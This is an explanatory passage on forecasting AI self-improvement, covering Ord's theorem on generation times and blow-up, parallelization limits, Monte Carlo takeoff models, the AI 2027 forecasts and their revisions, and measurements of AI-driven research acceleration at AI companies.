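Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes an experiment on a problem with Jones's law, which puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. With a λ of 0.6, the law implies that a billion times as many researchers would shorten a six-month doubling to about a minute. As a counterexample, Trammell argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

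He therefore adds to his model the ability to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. If this ability grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows no faster than the technology, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In his model, an r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to expect a software explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

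To find out which case applies, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same length of time to make NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers could then see at what team size extra agents stop helping, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The fixed time limit matters because progress in a long project also slows as the easy improvements run out, which would again make the effects of λ and β hard to tell apart.

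AI companies could supply other evidence without running experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This figure indicates how much labour AI supplies, which is L in Jones's law, but not how much faster progress becomes when L doubles.

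A result about NanoGPT might not hold for the largest models, and adding more agents to the experiments can't fix that weakness. The argument over chips is about this same question of whether small experiments show what happens at full size. Researchers could repeat the trials at several sizes and see whether the measured elasticity changes. But the largest trials would need as much computing power as training a leading model, and only a few companies have that much.

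## How long each round of improvement takes

Jones's law and most of the other equations forecasters use assume that self-improvement is continuous, with software getting slightly better at every instant and each improvement immediately speeding up research. Developers, however, work in rounds that can take months. In each round, they train a model, use it in their research, and build what they learn into the next model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, shows that blow-up depends mainly on how quickly these rounds get shorter, and much less on how much AI improves in each one.

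### When a continuous equation blows up

If P(y) is a power law, growth that is faster than exponential always blows up. Ord asks whether this is true of other progress functions. At speed P(y), a small gain dy takes a time of dy/P(y), just as driving a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up these times, from the starting level y₀ to infinity, gives

total time = ∫ dy/P(y), from y₀ to ∞

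The level grows to infinity in a finite time if this total is finite and P(y) is positive at every level from y₀ upwards. If P(y) falls to zero at some level, progress never gets past it.

If P(y) = y², a level that starts at 1 becomes infinite after exactly one unit of time. If P(y) = y, it reaches a million after 13.8 units and a trillion after 27.6. In this second case, the time needed to reach a level grows without limit as the level rises, so the level never becomes infinite in a finite time.

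The function P(y) = y·log y lies between these two. Its percentage growth rate is log y, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But if y starts at e (about 2.7), it takes log(log Y) units of time to reach a level Y. That time also rises without limit as Y increases, so y never becomes infinite in a finite time. The level is about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two, 530 million after three and 5 × 10^23 after four.

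For a time, a curve that reaches infinity in finite time can be far behind one that never does. If P(y) is y^1.1 and y again starts at e, the level becomes infinite after about nine units of time. After 5.5 units, it is only about 32,000, while the y·log y curve has passed 10^100.

In Ord's example of how y·log y might arise, y is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log y because the researchers learn a little from each other. Kurzweil had already preferred this function in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

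The roboticist Hans Moravec reached the same function by experimenting with equations. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he writes that he was surprised that an exponent of 2 led to infinity. Exponents closer to 1 delayed the blow-up but never removed it. Multiplying y by 1 + log y instead gave enormously fast growth without blow-up, but squaring the factor 1 + log y brought the blow-up back.

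Few functions lie in this zone between exponential growth and blow-up, and slightly stronger diminishing returns would push growth out of it. Ord says that if he had considered only continuous equations, he would have treated the zone as little more than an interesting footnote.

### What changes when improvement comes in rounds

Suppose that AI improves in separate rounds, and that each round adds the square of the current level:

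y(n+1) = y(n) + y(n)²

Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10^13. Roodman's imaginary economy produced the same first few numbers. The continuous version, dy/dt = y², becomes infinite after one unit of time, when the version in rounds has only reached 2. The version in rounds always stays finite, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

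A computer that simulates dy/dt = y² in steps of one unit does the same arithmetic as a model in which each round of progress takes one unit of time. The simulation still gives finite answers after the date when the equation's solution becomes infinite. Those answers are wrong if progress is continuous, but if it comes in rounds, they are right and the infinity is an error caused by using a continuous equation.

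More frequent rounds bring the two versions closer together. If developers divide the unit of time into 10 rounds, each adding a tenth of the square of the current level, the level at the end is 6.1. With 100 rounds it is about 30, and with 1,000 rounds about 190. It becomes infinite only if there are infinitely many rounds.

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also comes in rounds, because the sound takes time to travel. If the two are 30 metres apart, each round lasts about a tenth of a second. A continuous equation is usually good enough for sound because the rounds are so short, but a round of AI improvement can last months or years.

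The rounds might get shorter as AI gets better, so Ord lets their length vary. He calls the time that one round takes the generation time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the amounts by which the level rises in each round. Ord's theorem is that the level blows up if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
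- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows beyond every limit.

If the rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit, infinitely many rounds fit before a fixed date, and the level passes every finite value by then. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date, so the level is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, the level stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are.

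Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass ten years.

Huge gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies the level by 2 raised to the power of that level. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to the level. Only the second loop reaches an infinite level in a finite time.

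The theorem is correct, but this example also shows that whether a loop blows up has little to do with how fast it grows on a human timescale. If both loops start at a level of 1, the one with huge gains passes 10^600 in just over two years. The other has gained only about 69 after fifty years, but it becomes infinite in the 101st year.

### Solomonoff's loop with a minimum round

Ord illustrates shrinking rounds with a simplified version of an old model. In it, computers double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on them do the work needed for the next doubling. Because those researchers now think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The rounds add up to four years and the gains have no limit, so both conditions hold and computer speed becomes infinite at that point. Yudkowsky's 2008 story about engineers running on their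 own chips used the same kind of series, starting from eighteen months.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff, one of AI's founders, assumed that the price of computing halved every four years and that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Spending on AI added artificial scientists, and each dollar added more as prices fell. At the highest rate of spending he considered, one year's budget would buy as much AI labour as all the human computer scientists supplied, if prices stayed the same. His equations then reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending they took 11 years, and with a hundredth they took a little over 21, less than five times as long as at the highest rate.

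Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025 a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost $10,000. Ten thousand of them, enough to match the computer scientists, would cost $100 million. If $10 million were spent each year from then on, his equation predicted infinite growth after eleven years. He called infinity "a bit high" but thought that at least a hundredfold growth in those years was very likely. He also warned that prices had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and that further ones were not guaranteed.

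Suppose that no round in the simplified version can take less than a month. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later round. From then on, computer speed doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year. This growth is exponential and never becomes infinite.

The table shows how many years it takes to reach various speeds, with and without a minimum round.

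| Speed compared with the start | No minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| About a thousand times | 4.0 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| About a million times | 4.0 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| About a trillion times | 4.0 | 6.8 | 22.0 |

Both minimums prevent blow-up, but a one-month minimum delays a thousandfold gain by less than four months, while a six-month minimum delays it by three years.

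If every round takes the same time, growth is exponential when each round doubles the speed and linear when each round adds a fixed amount. Growth is still super-exponential if the gain from each round rises with the square of the current level, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42.

Moravec (1999) refined the argument in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* by showing that the loop can blow up without regular doublings. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed follows Moore's law. If computers add it at a pace proportional to their speed, speed blows up. He thought this assumption was too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. Speed still blows up if it rises only as the square of knowledge, but not if it rises in direct proportion to knowledge.

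Modelling progress in discrete rounds gives the same result as modelling it continuously. Suppose that the first round takes two years and that machines of the nth generation are n times as fast as the first. The rounds last 24 months, 12, 8, 6 and so on, and their total grows without limit. If the machines are n² times as fast, the rounds last 24 months, 6, 2.7, 1.5 and so on, which add up to 3.3 years. That is sooner than if speed doubled with each generation, because the early generations improve more. The dividing line lies between n·log n, which is too slow for blow-up, and n·(log n)², which is fast enough, as it does for progress functions in the continuous case.

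### How short the rounds could become

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI has many improvement loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Improving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset, takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also finds that software has the shortest delays and chip production the longest, because companies have to build new factories.

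An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but a better scaffold improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Ord expects an agent that keeps doing this to run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improves. His argument is plausible, but he has no measurements of how soon this would happen.

Another objection is that AI companies don't wait for one round to finish before starting the next. They improve training methods, tools and finished models all at the same time, so progress may look continuous. Ord's answer is an equation in which the speed of progress depends on the level some time ago:

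dy/dt = P(y at time t − T)

Overlapping rounds can't produce blow-up by themselves if every improvement takes at least some fixed time T to affect research. If T is six months, for example, progress over the next six months depends only on levels that AI has already reached. Those levels are finite, so the level six months from now is also finite, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. Overlapping rounds could still make growth extremely fast if the delay is short.

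Doubling times can be misleading about how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose the level follows the sequence that begins 1, 2, 6, 42, and every round takes six months. In the fifth round, the level rises from 1,806 to about 3.3 million, which is nearly eleven doublings, or one every 17 days. In the next round, it doubles about every eight days. The doubling time approaches zero, as it does in Solomonoff's loop, but each round still takes six months and the level never becomes infinite.

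Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models learn by attempting tasks with checkable answers.

If rounds of improvement have a minimum length, he expects a takeoff to go through four phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI does more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, intelligence levels off near some ceiling. An equation with a blow-up might describe the period of shortening rounds well and then fail long before AI reaches any limit on intelligence.

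An intelligence explosion could end below the greatest possible intelligence, at a level that depends on the technology it began with. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than other kinds of hardware, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than other kinds of program. Training data might also lack information that some skills require.

### Measures that can reach infinity harmlessly

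Whether growth counts as super-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Elo points are logarithmic, so exponential progress in chess strength is linear in Elo. Super-exponential progress can likewise become exponential on a logarithmic scale. If strength follows y = e^(e^t), its logarithm is e^t.

Taking logarithms doesn't change whether growth blows up. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. For example, if strength y obeys dy/dt = y² and z is the natural logarithm of y, then dz/dt = e^z. Both equations describe the same history and reach infinity on the same date. Ord concludes that forecasters don't need to choose between a measure and its logarithm before looking for blow-up.

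Other changes of scale do matter. If an AI's reliability at some task rises by one percentage point a year, from 95 to 100 percent, the average number of attempts per mistake goes from 20 to 25, 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. A power law with q = 2 produces the same curve, even though the AI only improved at a steady pace until it stopped making mistakes. A forecaster who tracked attempts per mistake would correctly predict when that number becomes infinite, but would be wrong to infer that the AI was becoming infinitely intelligent.

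A coordinate singularity is an infinity that comes only from the coordinates used to measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that nothing at the horizon was actually infinite.

Ord warns of a similar weakness in METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent, measured by how long they take a skilled person. An AI that was perfectly reliable at every kind of task in the test, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover, such as creativity or continuing to learn after training. Another AI might solve much harder problems with far less computing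 power.

Software efficiency might have the same problem. Infinite efficiency would give an AI unlimited thinking time, but that might not help much in fields where there is no clear way to check answers. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems with checkable answers. So even if efficiency reached infinity, Ord writes, the resulting AI might not be better than people at everything.

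### Why measurements can't settle the question

The formula for total time shows why no finite set of measurements can settle whether blow-up will occur. As long as progress never stops, reaching any finite level takes a finite time, so whether the total time is finite depends on levels above those measured.

For example, suppose an AI measure starts at 1 and grows at a steady 10 percent a year, with continuous compounding, until it reaches a million. That takes 138 years, during which the data fit an exponential perfectly. If P(y) is then proportional to y², with no sudden change in speed, the measure becomes infinite ten years later. Conversely, a measure could follow a power law with q = 2 up to a million and then grow exponentially forever.

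Generation times have the same problem. In Solomonoff's loop, the first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, nearly four years in total, whether or not a round must last at least one month. An observer therefore couldn't tell from these times alone whether they will keep halving, but might be able to predict it by understanding what limits the length of a round.

A rising growth rate isn't enough to identify blow-up. Ord imagines that an important measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 points a month, growth is super-exponential, but the measure never becomes infinite. In a power law that blows up, the growth rate rises more and more steeply. It might be 10, 12.5, 16.7, 25 and then 50 percent a month, with the measure becoming infinite one month later. If the rate instead kept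 rising by 2.5 points a month, it would be 15 percent in the third month rather than 16.7. Existing measures of AI ability are probably too rough to detect that difference.

A forecaster can get a definite answer by assuming a power law, because an exponent measured today then applies at every level, but the answer comes largely from that assumption. Ord recommends measuring the exponent, and also tracking whether it is rising or falling and how far developers could still shorten each round.

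### Whether the difference matters in practice

There is a strong objection to caring whether growth blows up, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. In the sequence that begins 1, 2, 6, 42, six six-month rounds multiply the level about 10^13-fold in three years. People living through that would have little interest in the distinction. Real growth will presumably run into physical limits in either case, and it could reach them just as abruptly without a blow-up.

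Ord largely accepts this. He points out that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve. A decade of progress would then happen every year, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less, which doesn't require progress to reach infinity or even to grow super-exponentially. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) goes further and doubts that discussions of AI safety should focus on whether an explosion will happen.

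As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a detailed reply to Ord's paper. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His theorem makes literal blow-up much less likely, but it doesn't establish this broader claim, because it allows growth fast enough to count as an explosion by almost anyone's definition.

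The length of a round matters more for predicting when an intelligence explosion will happen than whether it will. Suppose AI's level of ability starts at 1, and each six-month round raises it by a tenth of its square. In the corresponding continuous equation, the level becomes infinite after five years. With separate rounds, AI is only about six times better after five years, but 26 million times better after eight. A forecaster who used the continuous equation would be right to expect dramatic improvement, but would expect it about three years too early. If each round took two weeks, the forecast would be only a few months too early.

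The end of each round also gives people a chance to test the new system before using it to build the next. Ord worries that self-improvement would bring larger jumps between models, so that society would have less chance to learn from problems with moderately powerful ones. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, which is an extreme case, the sixth round takes the level from about 3 million to about 10 trillion. Someone who had carefully tested every earlier system would have seen none above a millionth of that final level.

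## Two simulations and what they establish

Most of the inputs to an equation for self-improving AI are uncertain, so the date from a single run is unreliable. Forecasters usually deal with this by using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws each input at random from a range the forecaster finds plausible, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs with a given outcome estimates its probability, provided the ranges and the equation are right.

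Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used this method to study what happens after AI takes over all the research at an AI company. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has used it to forecast both when that will happen and what will follow. Some of the group's published forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### A program of four lines

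Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins on the day the company puts its AI researchers to work. Full automation could mean AI that is slightly or vastly better than the human staff, so they define it as the ability to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking. They assume that its computing power stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

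The underlying equation is Jones's law, with thinking and computing power combined into research effort. The program advances by one doubling of software at a time and repeats four steps:

1. Double the level of the software.
2. Add the current doubling time to the date.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) to get the next one.
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

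Here r is the returns to research, reduced because computing power is fixed. If r is above 1, the exponent in step 3 is negative and the next doubling is shorter. The number p is the percentage by which research speeds up when thinking alone increases by 1 percent, and it sets how strongly r affects the doubling times.

Suppose r starts at 1.2, p is 0.3, and the limit is 33 doublings away, a nearly ten-billion-fold improvement. Each doubling is a little shorter than the last until the seventh, which takes 89 percent as long as the first. By then r has fallen below 1, so the doublings start to lengthen. The twentieth takes 2.3 times as long as the first, and the twenty-fifth takes nine times as long. The explosion fades because of step 4, without which software would become infinite in finite time.

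### Where the inputs came from

The forecaster has to supply p and three other inputs that Davidson and Houlden consider more important than p: the initial speed-up, the starting value of r, and the distance to the limits of software.

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves just after the takeover than it did from 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median the first doubling takes eleven days. Every later doubling time is a multiple of the first, so raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 makes the whole explosion sixteen times faster.

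Much of the evidence for this range is opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to 10 for software alone, because they attribute half of recent progress to software. When the researchers considered each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the mean rose to 14, or 28 for software.

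Breaking up the question nearly tripled the answer, so the researchers probably had no firm number in mind. METR (2026) found similar weaknesses in a survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. With some further assumptions, this gives another estimate, a 21-fold speed-up.

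Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They derive this range from records of past software research, with adjustments, much as Forethought derived its range of 0.5 to 2.

The distance to the limits is the least certain input. The estimate starts with an AI trained with 10^28 calculations, which could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person does. Added to this are guesses about how far learning could improve beyond the human level, for example through better data. The total is between 6 and 16 factors of ten. Better software and more computing power have together improved AI training by about a factor of ten a year recently, so the total corresponds to roughly 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

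### What the random draws gave

| Progress, at the recent rate | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

The left-hand column counts progress from all sources. Since computing power stays fixed in the simulation, all of that progress has to come from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which the company has to retrain its models from scratch and another in which AI takes over the research gradually. Neither changed their main conclusion that progress over a year could easily be three times faster than now and might be ten times faster, but won't be thirty times faster without a radically new kind of AI.

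Some of these conclusions follow directly from the inputs. If the limit is at most 16 years of progress away, no run can contain 30 years of it. The roughly 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first also follows directly from the range for r. Davidson and Houlden draw their inputs from log-uniform distributions, which give equal probability to equal ratios, so r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. With a range of 0.4 to 3.6, 58 percent of the draws are above 1, but with a range of 0.3 to 3, only 48 percent would be. Nobody has good evidence for preferring one of these ranges to the other.

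The table is more informative because its numbers depend on how the inputs interact. Making ten years of progress in one year is much less likely than making three, because it requires both a high r and a distant limit.

### Whether the apparatus misleads

Davidson and Houlden call the model "extremely basic" and compare it to a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They list "garbage in, garbage out" among its limitations and tell readers not to trust the exact numbers.

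One critic still thought that the paper looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. It was about forty pages long and included growth equations and a Monte Carlo simulation, but some of its most important inputs were guesses. For example, it estimated that better data could make learning "at least 3x and plausibly 300x" more efficient. The critic asked why the upper figure was not three thousand or three million, and worried that people who read only the summary would mistake the formality for evidence.

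Davidson replied that the model was four lines of code and that the paper was long because it looked at each input in several ways. The code let readers see what his guesses implied and replace them with their own. He said his estimate of the limits had some evidence behind it, since he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of particular gains. But he agreed that the real uncertainty was much larger than the simulation's range, and he removed "exactly" from a description that said the paper evaluated "exactly how dramatic" the explosion would be.

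The critic was right about the limits, because a range based on informal guesses shouldn't rule out values beyond it, and a wider range would make the most extreme explosions more likely. But leaving out the program wouldn't have improved the forecast, as Davidson correctly argued. People who say an explosion would "probably fizzle out" have also guessed r and the distance to the limit, and nobody can check what they guessed.

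### The models behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a future in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. The scenario drew on two models, one for when coding would be automated and one for the takeoff afterwards.

The takeoff model relied less on r. For each milestone, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI's help, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up research. If people alone would need four years, and AI makes research 5 times faster at the start of the stage and 25 times faster by the end, the stage takes a little under five months. The method is easy to follow, but it depends mainly on an estimate of how long people would take to build something nobody knows how to build. Davidson and Houlden calculated that their model gave only about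 a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median *AI 2027* forecast.

The other model estimated when the takeoff would begin by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into fifty months.

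The blogger titotal published a long critique of this model. One objection was that the forecasters gave little reason for choosing a curve that goes to infinity, even though that choice largely determined the result. For example, suppose that AI will automate coding when its time horizon reaches a month of work, and that the first doubling takes five months. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, this takes 31 months if each doubling is shorter than the last, as on the infinite curve, and 47 months if every doubling takes the same time. Starting from 15 seconds, it takes 40 and 77 months respectively. On the infinite curve, starting with a horizon one-sixtieth as long therefore delays automation by only nine months.

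A graph the forecasters had shared was also wrong, because its curve didn't match the model. One of them, Eli Lifland, accepted some of titotal's points and agreed to change the write-up.

The forecasters also didn't all expect the explosion in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but by publication his median had moved to 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), co-author Scott Alexander wrote that some of the forecasters had medians as late as the early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

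### A new model and moving dates

In December 2025, the group replaced both models with a single one, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its central quantity is effective compute:

effective compute = computing power used in training × software efficiency

The model assigns a level of effective compute to each milestone, such as an AI that can do all of a company's coding. Software efficiency rises with research effort, which depends on coding labour, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. As effective compute rises, AI supplies more of the coding and better taste, which raises software efficiency further. This is the same loop as in Davidson and Houlden's program, but it starts before AI has taken over the research.

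Full automation of coding came three to five years later in the new model than in the old one, largely because of the new model's assumption that AI would speed up research less before that point.

Changing a single input could move the dates much further, shifting the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examined this input, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder. METR's researcher doubted that anyone could estimate it well, because the time horizon itself is too poorly defined, and recommended measuring more directly how much AI speeds up work.

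By August the forecasters had come to a similar view. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtracted 1 from it, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and estimated how long the remainder takes to double. If uplift is now 2 and the remainder doubles every six months, uplift will be 3 in six months, 5 in a year and 17 in two years.

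The group's dates moved both earlier and later. The rows in the table aren't directly comparable because their milestones differ. An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is one that could replace the best human research team.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 |
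| February 2026 | Median for an automated coder is 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The April change, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came only about three months after the group published the new model. Forecasters should revise their estimates in response to evidence, but such frequent revision means that the width of any one published range doesn't fully measure how unsure they are.

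### Comparing the predictions with events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own group's forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, and raised this to about 75 percent using data up to July 2026.

The individual results behind the average differ widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew almost exactly as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only two-thirds as fast as on the mistaken graph.

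AI's contribution to the speed of research, the quantity closest to an intelligence explosion, was only about 17 percent of what the forecasters had predicted, by their own scoring. They missed mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. All such models are open to this kind of error, since even the estimate of their most important input's present value can be badly wrong.

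By contrast, METR's later investigation of Anthropic found evidence of acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

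In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

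A result outside 96 percent of the simulated histories is strong evidence against a model, if the measurement is right. The forecasters looked for the cause but couldn't settle on one. To get new dates, they kept the model and its ranges but used only the simulated histories with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median moved later.

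Filtering like this is a sensible way to learn about the inputs if the equations are right. If the equations are wrong, the surviving histories may be those in which an odd combination of inputs offsets the error, and there is no reason to expect such a combination to keep giving correct answers. The forecasters also tried simpler methods, most of which extended a single trend, and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but several of the methods use Anthropic's own reports about its staff, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

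Their final forecasts depend partly on judgement. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### How secure the new measurement is

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun to matter, but outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.4-times acceleration, AI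 alone speeds up the work by only about 1.3 times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers a rival explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. One model he cites implies that progress would be about 1.24 times as fast if experimental computing alone grew at twice its usual rate.

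Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff, some of whom said in informal polls that AI made their work 12 times faster. He calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would do better to fire 98 percent of its researchers than to give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about this trade-off, they typically answered that a team would give up 40 percent of its staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By his calculation, those answers imply that AI speeds up researchers only about 1.3 times and overall progress by 10 to 12 percent.

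That comparison probably understates AI's contribution. GPT-5.2 was itself a useful assistant, so the question measures what researchers have gained since that model, not what they have gained over having no AI. But the gap between 1.1 and 1.7 greatly affects the forecast dates. Suppose the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every six months. A speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 would then reach 5 in early 2028, while a speed-up of 1.1 would not reach 5 until the middle of 2029.

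Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates dramatically. Tadepalli adds that METR's measurements are not evidence about the later step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, and that this step may depend on data from outside the laboratory.

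### What companies and testers have measured

Other measurements concern particular inputs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

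These figures measure how much labour AI supplies, which is an input to the AI Futures Model, but not the speed of research. If such tasks made up all of a researcher's work, and the agents' successes took no human time, completing 46 percent of them would make the researcher 1.85 times as fast, up from 1.3 times in March. The true gain is probably smaller, since researchers must check the agents' work, wait for experiments, and decide what to try. OpenAI had cautioned in September, in its first *Research acceleration* report, that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of how much its researchers used AI. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

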